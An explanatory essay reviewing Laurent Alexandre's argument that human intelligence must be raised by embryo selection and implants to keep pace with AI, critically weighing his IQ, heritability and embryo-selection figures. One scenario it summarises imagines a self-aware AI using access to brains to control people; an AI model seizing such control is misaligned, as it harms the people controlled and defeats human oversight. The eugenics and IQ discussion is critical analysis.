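# Laurent Alexandre on raising human intelligence in response to AI

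## Who Laurent Alexandre is and why he wants human intelligence raised

Laurent Alexandre is a French surgeon, entrepreneur and essayist. He argues that people will need much higher intelligence to hold their own against artificial intelligence (AI), and that embryo selection, genetic modification and brain implants will supply it. He qualified as a urologist but did not practise surgery for long, according to a profile in the doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. He then studied at Sciences Po, took an MBA at the business school HEC and attended the École nationale d'administration, which then trained France's senior civil servants. He went on to found the health website Doctissimo, which sold seven years later for 140 million euros, half of which went to him. He then bought DNAVision, a company that sequences whole human genomes, and began writing a column for the weekly L'Express.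 He published *La guerre des intelligences* ("The war of the intelligences") in 2017 and rewrote it in 2023 for the ChatGPT era. Since then he has co-written *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop studying") and a book on the 2027 French presidential election. He defended the first in an interview with Nicolas de Pape, *Face à l'IA, l'université envoie nos enfants au casse-pipe*. The second led to an interview with Jérôme Colombain (2026), *Nous devons limoger tous les hauts fonctionnaires qui ne comprennent pas l'IA*.

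Most of Alexandre's argument relies on IQ. An IQ score ranks a person's performance on a set of mental tests against other people's. Test makers try the questions on a large sample, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15, and read each score off a bell curve. About 1 person in 6 scores above 115, 1 in 40 above 130 and 1 in 750 above 145, according to *What AI scores while we can still keep score* (2026), an essay on applying this measure to machines. Because the score is a ranking, 130 does not mean 30 percent more intelligence than 100. The neuroradiologist Luc Picard (2018), in *La Guerre des Intelligences*, a review of the first edition, notes that Alexandre concedes IQ is a mediocre measure but still rests much of his case on it.

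Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It describes a population, so a heritability of 50 percent does not mean that half of anyone's intelligence comes from their genes. It also depends on circumstances. If a country gave every child equally good schooling, one source of difference would disappear and heritability would rise, even though nobody's DNA had changed. Eugenics is the attempt to improve the inherited qualities of a population, through either state policy or many private choices.

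### The argument

Alexandre gives the whole case in an article he wrote in 2023 for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire, a French political journal. He writes as a polemicist and jumps about, so it helps to put the steps in order:

1. In a knowledge economy, intelligence brings income, influence and status.
2. AI makes intelligence almost free, while human intelligence stays scarce and slow to produce.
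3. School cannot raise human intelligence, or narrow the gaps in it, fast enough to keep up.
4. Gaps that large, in such an economy, threaten democracy.
5. Medicine and electronics will soon be able to raise intelligence directly.
6. Therefore the state should equalise brains rather than incomes.

Part of Alexandre's argument is economic. In the 2017 book he already calls intelligence "the mother of all inequalities", and Picard reports a forecast that the minimum IQ a person needs to stay competitive with AI would climb steeply from the 2030s. The 2023 article contrasts the school for biological brains, which takes thirty years to train an engineer or a radiologist, with the school for AI systems, which takes hours. Alexandre compares the first to the medicine of 1750 and cites figures on genes and class sizes to explain why it fails. His case for raising intelligence by other means relies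 heavily on these figures, because those means would be unnecessary if schooling were enough.

Alexandre thinks democracy is under threat because companies have industrialised AI very quickly, while nobody has begun to democratise biological intelligence. He fears a society of what the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls "gods and useless", in which a small class understands and runs the machines and everybody else has no economic function. He writes that the elites of 2050 will pay for enhancement because they will fear that less gifted people might wreck the social order, just as the nineteenth-century bourgeoisie paid for hygiene and vaccination because the microbes of the poor threatened them too.

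From this he derives a "droit opposable à l'intelligence", a right to intelligence that citizens could enforce against the state in court, as they have been able to do for housing in France since 2007. He expects a right to a high IQ for all to become as obvious as equality between the sexes. In the article he does not specify the level of ability the state would owe, the treatment it would have to offer, or what would happen if parents refused it. Everyone cannot literally have a high IQ, because the test makers would reset the average to 100. He must mean that everyone should have the ability that earns a high score on today's scale. That goal is coherent, but it would leave people ranked against one another much as before unless the treatment helped the weakest most.

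Alexandre offers the right to intelligence as an alternative to universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen whether or not they work. He says Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposes public payments for people whom ChatGPT outclasses. Alexandre calls basic income a nightmare that would park people from the day they leave school until they enter a nursing home, and writes that brain development should be universal instead. He objects on grounds of dignity and purpose, and he has a point that money alone would not give people a role. But this does not show that a state must choose between the two, and his own timeline makes that choice harder to justify. He expected a social crisis as soon as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, came into wide use, but he dates enhancement from 2040. For the years between, the article proposes better teaching but no basic income.

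He attributes the resistance to all this to self-interest. He argues that politicians and intellectuals treat IQ as taboo because they unconsciously want to keep a monopoly on the intelligence that sets them apart from the masses. He offers no evidence for this motive, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. People have other reasons to be wary of IQ, including doubts about what the tests capture, which he does not address in the article. He also argues that nobody can manage what nobody measures, just as a doctor would not follow lung cancer without a scanner or diabetes without testing blood sugar. That is a reasonable case for collecting data on cognitive ability, whatever anyone's motives.

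### Stages, scenarios and the line between forecast and advice

Alexandre expects the change to come in two stages, dated in the headings of the Brazilian edition of the 2023 book, Alexandre (2024), *A guerra das inteligências na era do ChatGPT*. The first, from 2025 to 2040, is a "brief era" of educational technology in which software adapts lessons to each pupil. The second, from 2040 to 2060, is the "transhumanist school". Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In the article, too, education becomes a branch of medicine from 2040. Geneticists and neurobiologists join the school staff, and the aim shifts from fitting teaching to the brain to altering the brain itself, either before birth, by selecting or modifying embryos, or afterwards, by electronic means.

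The book then sketches three futures, which Olivier Jehin summarises in a critical review for the Brussels news service, Agence Europe's *La guerre des intelligences*:

- **Conservative refusal.** Voters hurt by automation elect a party that promises to put everything back as it was and resists implants and embryo selection. Alexandre calls the refusers the "Amish of intelligence". In the 2017 edition, Picard reports, they remain a minority, and humanity splits into a group with extremely high IQs and another that counts as mentally deficient by comparison and lives on a special minimum benefit.
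- **A race for intelligence.** Countries and rival groups, still divided by religion and ethnicity, enhance their populations in order to dominate one another.
- **Neuronal dictatorship.** Technology companies, autocrats or single parties use the new access to people's brains to control them. Eventually a self-aware AI might do so.

Jehin observes that none of these outcomes is happy and that they could overlap. It is also odd that Alexandre's list omits the outcome he wants, the "ultra-egalitarian society" he promises elsewhere in the book once enhancement has removed differences in ability. He warns in one heading that the march towards equal intelligence will begin with an explosion of inequality.

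Alexandre both forecasts that human intelligence will be raised and recommends it. He writes that raising mental ability will become a routine medical procedure and that the welfare state of 2050 will rest on neurotechnology. He expects AI to push a large part of the population to the margins, and parents to accept implants and embryo selection to spare their children that fate. He repeats this argument in a later interview, Revue Politique et Parlementaire's *L’Europe face à l’intelligence artificielle*. A reader could believe all of these forecasts and still be appalled by them. His recommendations are that France must "break" genetic determinism by 2050, that levelling out cognitive inequality should be the "obsession" of the state, and that the industrialisation of AI must go together with a democratisation of biological intelligence.

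In the difficult sentences, Alexandre gives advice in the future tense. He phrases his comparison of a coming right to a high IQ with equality between men and women as a forecast, but hardly anyone would choose that comparison for a development they regretted. His heading that the school of 2050 "devra" make all children as intelligent as ChatGPT can mean that it will have to or that it ought to. He also asks whether French intellectuals have the moral right to forbid modest families to raise their babies' IQ, and he plainly expects the answer no. His forecast fails if the techniques do not work or parents do not want them. Even if the forecast comes true, his recommendation still needs a separate moral argument.

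### How intelligent is the AI?

Alexandre considers raising human intelligence urgent because AI is improving quickly, which he measures in IQ points. He writes that in April 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had a verbal IQ of 155, higher than that of 99.989 percent of the French, and that ChatGPT's IQ was rising by 3 points a month.

He gives no source for either number. The 155 matches a result published a few days earlier in Scientific American by the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen (2023), in *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*. Roivainen copied questions from a standard adult IQ test into ChatGPT. Only five of the test's eleven parts could be given to a chatbot in writing: vocabulary, similarities, comprehension, general information and arithmetic. ChatGPT reached the maximum on similarities and information and solved every arithmetic problem. Roivainen estimated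 a verbal IQ of 155 from those five parts. But ChatGPT could not give the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, and Roivainen concluded that IQ tests alone miss some aspects of intelligence. Roivainen does not say which version of ChatGPT took the test. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a running list of such results, attributes the score to GPT-4 but marks this as an assumption.

Someone who already has nearly perfect marks cannot gain 3 points next month on the same test, so the monthly rise must come from somewhere else. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Alexandre's book of the same year, where a heading predicts that GPT-5 will be more intelligent than 80 percent of the French, which corresponds to an IQ of about 113. He may have meant verbal ability in one place and general ability in the other. If so, the gap between the two would be the main thing to know about these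 systems. PsyPost reports a study in which GPT-4 answered 79 percent of verbal questions correctly but only 53 percent of numerical ones.

The rate holds up less well. At 3 points a month, the 44 months from April 2023 to December 2026 would add 132 points, for an IQ of 287, more than 12 standard deviations above the mean. Among the roughly eight billion people alive, the highest scorer would be near 195, a level Alexandre's line crosses in the spring of 2024. Beyond that, the number is meaningless because there is no human left to rank the machine against. Alexandre was describing the rate at the time and did not promise that it would last, but he later raised it. *Laurent Alexandre and the Exponential Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast's account of a talk in January 2025, gives the gain as 1 point every 4.5 days, or nearly 7 a month, and puts human intelligence at a thousandth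 of AI's within a decade, a ratio that IQ cannot express because it is a ranking.

Other people have tried to place AI models on the human IQ scale, with much lower results. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* covers a site that gives models a public puzzle test and an unpublished one. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) describes a project that converts scores on twelve AI benchmarks into an estimated IQ.

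| Date | Model | IQ-style estimate | Alexandre's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GPT-4-turbo | about 75 (VentureBeat) | 173 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 on the public test, 116 on the unpublished one (CryptoSlate) | 227 |
| May 2026 | Best models | about 136 from benchmarks, 145 on the public test (VentureBeat) | 266 |

These numbers are uncertain too. The benchmark project sets its conversion curves by hand, and critics told its founder that AI's abilities are too uneven for any single score. The 20-point drop on the unpublished test may mean that some of the public questions were in o3's training data. Still, the project's results show a gain of roughly 60 points in 30 months, or 2 a month. Alexandre's figure of 3 a month was not far off, and was much closer than his figure for AI's level.

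Alexandre has been most nearly right about the pace of AI progress. Mathematics shows this best, because its contests publish how many people reach each level. According to *What AI scores while we can still keep score*, an OpenAI model in 2024 reached the standard needed to qualify for an advanced American school contest, which roughly 1 student in 600 meets. In 2025 a Google model took gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2026 systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored a perfect 42 out of 42 under the official grading, which about 1 American in 8 million manages. AI has also disproved the general Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials that had been open since 1939. Outside mathematics, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records gains in language, reasoning and coding during 2025 so rapid that tests can barely keep up.

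In the November 2026 interview *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, Alexandre predicted that AI would surpass nearly all humans in 2027. He also called for a ban on AI improving itself without control or making decisions without human permission. The evidence makes his 2027 date easier to believe than it would have been in 2023, which is a problem for his remedy. If he is right, enhancement that begins in 2040 would come thirteen years late, and the first enhanced children would not look for work until around 2060.

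## His claims about IQ, genes and inequality

Alexandre's case for altering brains depends on school failing, so he argues that DNA largely determines a child's intelligence before school starts. Picard reports that in the 2017 book Alexandre calls school an obsolete technology because "everything happens before birth". He supports this with figures on heredity, life expectancy and a fall in French IQ. Some of these figures come from sound research, but they support weaker conclusions than the ones he draws.

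### The 50 percent and the 64 percent

In *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*, Alexandre writes that DNA determines more than 50 percent of our intelligence. He cites Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist at King's College London and the author of *Blueprint* (2018). He adds that 64 percent of our differences in reading ability are genetic, which leaves about a third for family, school, effort and luck combined. He gives no separate source for the second figure, but it probably comes from a 2017 study of Dutch twins and their relatives by Swagerman and colleagues. The engineering school Mines Paris lists this study in a bibliography on the controversy. Swagerman's team measured how fluently people read words and attributed 64 percent of the variation to genes.

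Both numbers come from comparing relatives. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, so researchers measure how much more alike the identical pairs are. If the IQs of identical twins correlate at 0.80 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, the difference is 0.25, and doubling it gives a heritability of 50 percent. Twin studies of IQ usually produce estimates near that figure, lower for young children and higher for adults. "More than 50 percent" is therefore a fair twin estimate for adults.

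In *L'héritabilité*, the geneticist Dominique de Vienne distrusts all such estimates in humans because parents pass on habits and education as well as genes. Separating these effects cleanly would require placing newborns in randomly chosen families. Breeders can do the equivalent with plants and animals, but nobody can do it with people. De Vienne therefore expects the human figures to be too high, by an unknown amount.

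Studies that measure DNA directly give lower estimates than twin studies. Researchers at the University of York pooled studies of genes and education and attributed up to 25 percent of the differences in school results to DNA, according to the Quebec news site Pieuvre. That figure is for school results, not IQ, but it is still higher than the share they attributed to a household's social and economic position. Part of the gap may come from rare variants that DNA studies miss, and part may come from environmental effects that twin studies count as genetic.

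Comparing brothers and sisters helps to separate the effects of a child's genes from those of the home. Each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, and the parents' income cannot influence which half. Estimates of genetic influence on schooling and test scores are generally lower still when made within families. Some of what looks like a child's own genetic advantage comes from the home and the parents' social position.

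### What heritability leaves open

Even if the figure of 50 percent were exact, it would describe a population, not a person. De Vienne points out that if genes supplied half of a person's IQ, cancelling their effects would halve the score, which is absurd. Almost everyone inherits two ears, yet the heritability of ear number is zero because the rare exceptions come from accidents. Plomin adds in *Is Intelligence Hereditary?* that a childhood illness can make a person develop differently than expected from their genes.

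A heritability of 50 percent leaves much room for differences that aren't genetic. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance (the standard deviation squared) is 225. Genetic differences would account for half of that, leaving 112.5 for everything else. People with the same genetic value for IQ would therefore still differ with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, the square root of 112.5. Two of them picked at random would be 12 points apart on average, compared with 17 for two people picked from the whole population.

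In fairness to Alexandre, teachers cannot influence all of that remainder, which includes luck, illness and errors in the test. But heritability does not limit what a new environment can do, because it is measured only in the environments people already have. Better food has made populations taller while height remained highly heritable.

The same has happened with test scores. In *Declining global IQ*, Franck Ramus discusses an analysis of 300,000 people in 72 countries who took the same puzzle test between 1948 and 2020. Scores rose by 2.4 points a decade until 1985 and by 1.8 a decade afterwards, about 15 points in all. That is one standard deviation in roughly three generations, which is far too fast for genes to be the cause.

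Heritability may also vary with wealth. A 2003 twin study by the American psychologist Eric Turkheimer found that environment influenced IQ more in poor families, according to a review of Claude Lévy-Leboyer's *L'intelligence en 6 grandes questions* (2011). Later researchers have found this pattern more often in the United States than in Europe. If it holds in France at all, Alexandre's 50 percent figure is least reliable for the children he worries about most.

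### Bourdieu and the bookshelves

Alexandre aims much of this at the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. With Jean-Claude Passeron, Bourdieu argued that school reproduces social inequality while claiming to offer equal chances. As *École, QI et inégalités* (Winkel, 2023) summarises their argument, school presents the culture of the dominant classes as the legitimate one, marks pupils against it, and so turns social differences into differences in results. Alexandre replies that Bourdieu reversed cause and effect. He writes that middle-class children read well because they inherited good genes, not because their parents own books.

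This argument has some merit. Parents who are fluent readers pass on their genes and also buy books, so a link between books at home and children's reading does not show that the books improve reading. Swagerman's team concluded that parents and children resembled one another in reading for genetic reasons and found no sign of cultural transmission. But reading words fluently is a narrow skill, and Bourdieu's theory also covers what people achieve with their skills and diplomas. An article by the collectif Langevin Wallon, a group writing on the education site Café pédagogique, cites a finding that people from working-class families are 20 percent less likely to become managers than others with equivalent qualifications, a gap that inherited reading ability does not readily explain.

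Alexandre also quotes Ramus, a cognitive scientist at the École normale supérieure, as saying that on average the most socially disadvantaged people are also the most genetically disadvantaged. The collective calls the sentence nonsense and traces it to a March 2017 Le Monde article about the harm that poverty does to the brain from birth. Both claims could be true, and if they are, Alexandre has repeated only the one that suits his argument.

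Institut Sapiens, the think tank he co-founded in 2017, takes a much more social view in *Pour que chacun devienne maître de son destin* (2019), by Olivier Babeau and Guillaume Moukala Same. They blame unequal homes, ill-prepared teachers, public money that flows to areas where pupils already succeed, and young people who rule themselves out. They cite an OECD estimate that social background explains 20 percent of performance in mathematics at age 15. They propose longer teacher training and think school can reduce social inequalities at least in part. Alexandre could answer that "social background" includes whatever genes the parents passed on, and the OECD figure doesn't show how much of the effect is genetic.

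### What school can do

His main evidence against school is a French reform that halved the size of first-year primary classes in the poorest areas. He reports that pupils in the smaller classes gained 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics over a control group. The share of pupils in very great difficulty fell from 40 to 37 percent in French and from 40 to 34 percent in mathematics.

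These numbers are consistent with one another. If 40 percent of pupils on a bell curve score below a line, raising every score by 0.08 standard deviations leaves 37 percent below it, and raising every score by 0.13 leaves 35 percent. On a scale like IQ's, these gains would be 1.2 and 2 points. Alexandre is right that this is a modest return on a very expensive reform.

However, the control group also went to school, so the comparison measures what a child gains from a smaller class and not from being taught at all. To measure the effect of schooling itself, researchers study cases such as changes in the law that kept some pupils in school longer than others. The psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled such studies in 2018, covering more than 600,000 people, and found that each additional year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. This is hard to reconcile with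 the claim that everything happens before birth.

This evidence does less to undermine a narrower claim that Alexandre also makes, which is that school fails to close gaps. A year of teaching that lifts every pupil by 3 points leaves the gaps between them unchanged. He told Alain Bloëdt (2018), in *La gestion des inégalités intellectuelles*, that France had given everyone the baccalauréat and opened its universities without democratising intelligence. The collectif Langevin Wallon, which shares none of his politics, also notes that expanding upper secondary and higher education did not notably reduce inequality. But it disagrees with him about the cause, because it thinks schools expect working-class children to have skills that they never teach them. If so, teaching those skills might reduce inequality where admitting more pupils did not.

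### Fourteen years of life, four points of IQ

According to Picard, Alexandre also writes that life expectancy is 14 years longer for a person with a very high IQ than for one with a low IQ. Catherine Calvin and colleagues pooled 16 studies in 2011 and found that each extra 15 points of IQ in youth was associated with a 24 percent lower risk of death in the years that followed. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years of age, so a reduction of that size corresponds to about three more years of life. A gap of 14 years would require a difference of about 65 points, such as between IQs of 67 and 133, so the claim is plausible for the extremes but misleading for almost everyone else.

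It also does not show that intelligence itself lengthens life, since poverty and illness in childhood can both lower test scores and shorten lives. Alexandre himself links childhood illness to lower IQ. Picard reports his remark that installing latrines would raise a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because latrines protect children's brains from infectious disease.

The fall in French IQ is the weakest of Alexandre's figures. He puts it at 4 points between 1990 and 2009. The figure evidently comes from a 2015 paper by Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn, whose abstract the blogger James Thompson (2015) quotes. The paper reports a fall of 3.8 points from 1999 to 2008–9, so Alexandre or his source has the starting date nine years too early. Its sample was 79 people aged 30 to 63, who took both the 1999 version of a standard adult test and its successor. They did worse against the older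 norms than against the new ones, and Dutton and Lynn inferred that the population's IQ had fallen in between.

Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021), in *No negative Flynn effect in France*, reanalysed the same data and found a significant decline only in the parts of the test that depend mainly on cultural knowledge. (The Flynn effect is the long rise in test scores.) A second sample gave the same result. In the five parts that had declined, about a quarter of the questions had become harder for people of equal ability, and the size of the decline in each part correlated at 0.95 with how much that part relied on culture. For example, if schoolbooks no longer mention a public figure, fewer people each decade will be able to answer a question about that person, even if they are no less intelligent. Gonthier (2023), in *L’évolution de l’intelligence humaine*, reported two new studies covering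 two decades, which also found no decline in average intelligence in France.

Ramus also rejects the claim that French IQ has fallen, partly because a sample of 79 people is too small, which makes him an awkward ally for Alexandre. Scores on certain tests have recently fallen in some other countries, including Germany, so the general worry has some basis. It also spread well beyond Alexandre's readers. In October 2018, the left-wing deputy Lachaud submitted a written question to the prime minister, *Politique de l'intelligence*, which took the French fall as established and asked for a policy to deal with it. The government answered in December 2019 that scientists were far from agreeing.

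The claim would not help Alexandre much even if it were true. A population's genes barely change in ten years, so a real loss of 4 points would be evidence that surroundings strongly affect intelligence.

### The statement in Le Monde

In April 2018 the geneticist Axel Kahn and twenty other researchers published a statement in Le Monde against what they called "fake news" about genes and intelligence. Le Quotidien du Médecin presents it as a reply to Alexandre's remarks on the heritability of intelligence. Kahn told Le Quotidien that Alexandre had become an ardent champion of transhumanism and praised it in almost an article a week. The newspaper also uses the word "propagandist", in quotation marks. Alexandre had already written on the subject in L'Express, including a column that proposed encouraging gifted women to have more children.

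The signatories included specialists in genetics, neurobiology and the history and sociology of science, according to Biopolitical Times' *French scientists call for stop to “fake news” about genetics and intelligence*. They objected to pseudoscientific claims about genes and intelligence, particularly those concerning social class, ethnicity and gender. They mainly argued that, apart from harmful genetic anomalies, research had not identified any variant that undoubtedly produces differences in thinking or behaviour through a strictly biological chain of causes. They added that scientists who claim to speak for their discipline and misuse such figures breach scientific ethics, a charge that fits working researchers better than Alexandre, a surgeon turned essayist.

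The Harvard geneticist David Reich had given a good example of the missing chain a month earlier, in a New York Times article that CIFPR's *ARMÉNIE 24 AVRIL, anniversaire de la mise à feu et à sang* (2018) reproduces. One team found 74 genetic variants that are more common in Europeans with more years of education. A second team, in Iceland, found that these variants also tend to make people have children later. So the variants may lengthen schooling by delaying parenthood, which has nothing to do with intelligence.

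But the signatories ask for more than Alexandre's figures need. A heritability estimate can be sound even when nobody knows which variants are involved or how they act, just as people knew that height ran in families long before anyone sequenced a genome. The search for variants was moving quickly, too. UP' Magazine's *Discovery of a thousand unknown genes believed to be involved in intelligence* describes a study of nearly 270,000 people in which Danielle Posthuma's team in Amsterdam linked 1,016 genes to intelligence. Those links are statistical, so they don't meet the signatories' standard, but they make it harder to dismiss the whole subject as fake. The signatories' strongest objection was to the word "determines".

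The dispute has continued since the statement. In May 2025 France's scientific council for education, of which Ramus is a member, proposed that teachers should know the sources of diversity among pupils, including genetic factors alongside family, social, environmental and cultural ones. Stéphane Foucart (2025) attacked this as the return of old ideas disguised as a simple scientific finding.

### Social groups and countries

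Alexandre is more cautious about race than his reputation suggests. Reich had argued in the same article that geneticists could no longer ignore average genetic differences between populations, and that their silence left the subject to people who make racist claims without evidence. Alexandre answered in a column that CIFPR also reproduces. He repeats that genes account for nearly two thirds of intellectual differences between individuals, a higher figure than the "more than 50 percent" he used in 2023. But he says he is fiercely opposed to opening this Pandora's box, because racists would exploit comparisons of IQ by race. He argues that in this exceptional case scientists must put the equality of all human groups before truth.

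His fear was reasonable. Payton Gendron, the gunman who murdered ten Black people in Buffalo in 2022, cited mainstream genetic studies, including a 2018 paper in Nature Genetics, according to an article on Amnesty International's website.

Yet Alexandre does not keep to his own rule. Picard reports that in the 2017 book he puts the average IQ of Singapore and Hong Kong 10 points above that of France. The readers he worries about are unlikely to distinguish between countries and races. He also repeats Ramus's sentence about the genes of the poor, which compares social groups. De Vienne explains that heritability cannot support such comparisons, because two populations can each show a high heritability for a trait while the difference between their averages comes entirely from their environments. De Vienne adds that a population's average IQ correlates with its rate of schooling. And if cultural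 changes made a test harder for the French within ten years, comparing French scores with Singaporean ones is even riskier.

When Alexandre talks about less gifted people, he mostly expresses alarm on their behalf. He told Bloëdt that no technology can raise people's cognitive abilities, least of all theirs, and that the welfare state can redistribute money but not IQ points. He says one French child in three leaves school unable to summarise a five-line text. He thinks the idea of retraining every seven years may please the elite but must terrify anyone "more modest on the cognitive level". His sympathy seems real, though he speaks of these people as a fixed class whose limits teaching can't change.

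In the 2023 article, he writes that schools are steering children into the jobs AI threatens most, and that this promises France plenty more "yellow vests", a reference to the protest movement that began in November 2018 over fuel taxes. He is talking about the children's job prospects and makes no claim about the protesters' intelligence.

### Admitting inequality in order to abolish it

Alexandre rejects the objection that all this is fatalism, arguing that people must admit genetic inequality before they can abolish it. He told Bloëdt that as long as France denies genetic determinism, it will not fund the research on teaching that could one day "dynamite" it, as medicine has already done with many determinisms of health. He estimates that the world has spent about 100 billion dollars on breast cancer research since 1960, but says it spends nothing to help the child who will be "intellectually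 handicapped" beside the AI of 2050.

This is a serious reply, because Alexandre wants to remove genetic disadvantages, not use them to justify leaving people where they are. He is also right that a wrong diagnosis can waste decades. But a genetic cause does not require a genetic remedy. De Vienne gives the example of an inherited tendency to high blood pressure, which doctors treat with drugs, less salt and healthier habits. In the 2018 interview Alexandre seemed to accept this, since he wanted research into teaching. By 2023 his main remedies were embryo selection, genetic modification and electronic brain implants.

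## Embryo selection and brain implants: what they could add

Alexandre's remedies would act on either the embryo or the living brain. In his 2023 article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he supports brain implants by quoting Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes them and who said he would have no problem putting one in his own children. In a later interview with the same journal, Alexandre said that access would not be a problem because the price would fall, as it did for mobile phones. He had told Bloëdt in the winter of 2018–2019 that no technology could raise people's abilities, which is consistent with his 2023 position because in 2023 he was describing future techniques. Of those techniques, embryo selection has advanced furthest, and companies now sell it.

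### How embryo selection works

1. A woman takes hormones so that several eggs ripen at once. A doctor collects the eggs and a laboratory fertilises them. This is in vitro fertilisation, or IVF.
2. About five days later, an embryologist removes a few cells from the outer layer of each embryo, which would form the placenta.
3. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells.
4. Software turns the DNA into a polygenic score. At each variant it counts the copies the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), multiplies the count by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights come from studies of people whose DNA and test results researchers already had.
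5. The parents choose an embryo and the clinic transfers it to the womb.

Embryo selection means choosing among embryos without altering their DNA. Doctors used to pick the embryo that looked healthiest, and later began testing for conditions such as Down syndrome and cystic fibrosis, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. In 2021, the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score.

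The best-known seller today is Nucleus Genomics, a New York startup whose investors include Peter Thiel's venture firm. Komando (2026) reports in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that couples send in DNA data for up to 20 embryos. Nucleus examines more than 7 million positions in each, then scores the embryos for disease risk, eye color and IQ.

### How many points it could add

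Suppose parents pick the embryo with the highest IQ score out of n and ignore everything else. The child's expected advantage over an embryo picked at random is:

gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × E(n)

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score predicts. It is halved because only half of the genetic variance in a population appears among children of the same parents. E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. With an R² of 0.16 and ten embryos, the gain is 15 × 0.283 × 1.54, or 6.5 points.

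| R² of the score | 2 embryos | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 0.16 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| 0.19 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |

The first row is roughly where research stood a few years ago. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the average gain at about 2.5 IQ points, with a wide margin around it. They also found that in real families with many children, the child with the best genetic score for height was usually not the tallest. The last row uses the figure Nucleus published in September 2026.

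The formula overstates the gain because it assumes that every embryo is healthy and that the chosen one leads to a birth. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the US fertility doctors' society, warns in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that many IVF cycles yield too few embryos for a ranking to matter. Some patients have only one, so they gain nothing from selection. If the best of ten embryos fails to implant, the second best gives an expected gain of 4.6 IQ points rather than 7.1, even with an R² of 0.19. Parents who also want to avoid a disease will have to give up some of the IQ gain.

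The formula also assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it predicts differences between strangers. It usually predicts sibling differences less well, because differences between strangers' scores partly reflect their home environments, which siblings share. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, compared 3,306 pairs of British fraternal twins with 6,972 unrelated people. Only about half of the score's predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences within families, and socioeconomic status largely explained the rest. Plomin, the geneticist on whom Alexandre relies, co-wrote the paper.

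Lin and colleagues estimate that the best genetic score explains 11 percent of the variance in cognitive ability among unrelated people. At that accuracy, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add 5.4 IQ points. If the score's effect is half as strong between siblings, the gain falls to 2.7 points. The effect weakens much less in other samples, so the size of the reduction is still disputed.

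### The 14-point claim

Nucleus advertises a gap of 14 IQ points, which Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains is the expected difference between the best and the worst of ten embryos. By the company's own method, the best embryo is only 7.2 points above the average one. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and reported that it explained about 19 percent of the differences in cognitive ability within families. An R² of 0.19 in the formula above gives almost exactly the company's numbers. The arithmetic is therefore sound, but the advertised gap compares the best embryo with the worst, which parents choosing at random would get only one time in ten.

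The 19 percent figure is harder to judge. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical analysis, starts from a large sibling study that implied a ceiling of 14 percent for any score built from common variants. It simulates 100,000 families with ten embryos each and finds an upper bound of about 6 IQ points. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average.

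Nucleus's figure is above that ceiling, but not necessarily wrong. UK Biobank's reasoning test has only 13 questions, and Chloe Fawns-Ritchie and Ian Deary found in 2020 that people's scores on two sittings correlate at only about 0.6. Much of the variation in scores is noise that no DNA test could predict. If the studies behind the ceiling used tests that noisy, removing the noise would raise the ceiling from 14 to about 23 percent. This correction is reasonable because parents want to know about a child's ability, not the child's luck on the day of a test. But Komando cites an outside analysis that puts the real advantage nearer 5 points. All these figures come from models, and nobody has yet measured the IQ of a group of children selected this way.

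Even if Nucleus is right, its score is a poor guide to choosing between individual embryos. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5 and the score has an R² of 0.19, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the child with the higher IQ about 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest future IQ. The company will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

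ASRM goes further, saying that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening even for disease, and that choosing embryos for intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. Buyers have few other protections. Live Science (2026) notes that there is no agreed standard for when a score is accurate enough to use, and that companies face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their services.

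### Better than smaller classes?

In theory, Alexandre is right that embryo selection could do more than smaller classes, which he dismisses as a weak remedy. Smaller classes added 1.2 to 2 points on a scale like IQ's. Selecting among five embryos would add 2.8 points using a genetic score from a few years ago and 5.4 using Nucleus's.

However, the class-size figures are children's actual school results, while the embryo figures are predictions of adult IQ. Smaller classes also reach every pupil in the areas that get them, whereas embryo selection reaches only children conceived through IVF. An extra year of schooling produces a gain in the same range as smaller classes or embryo selection.

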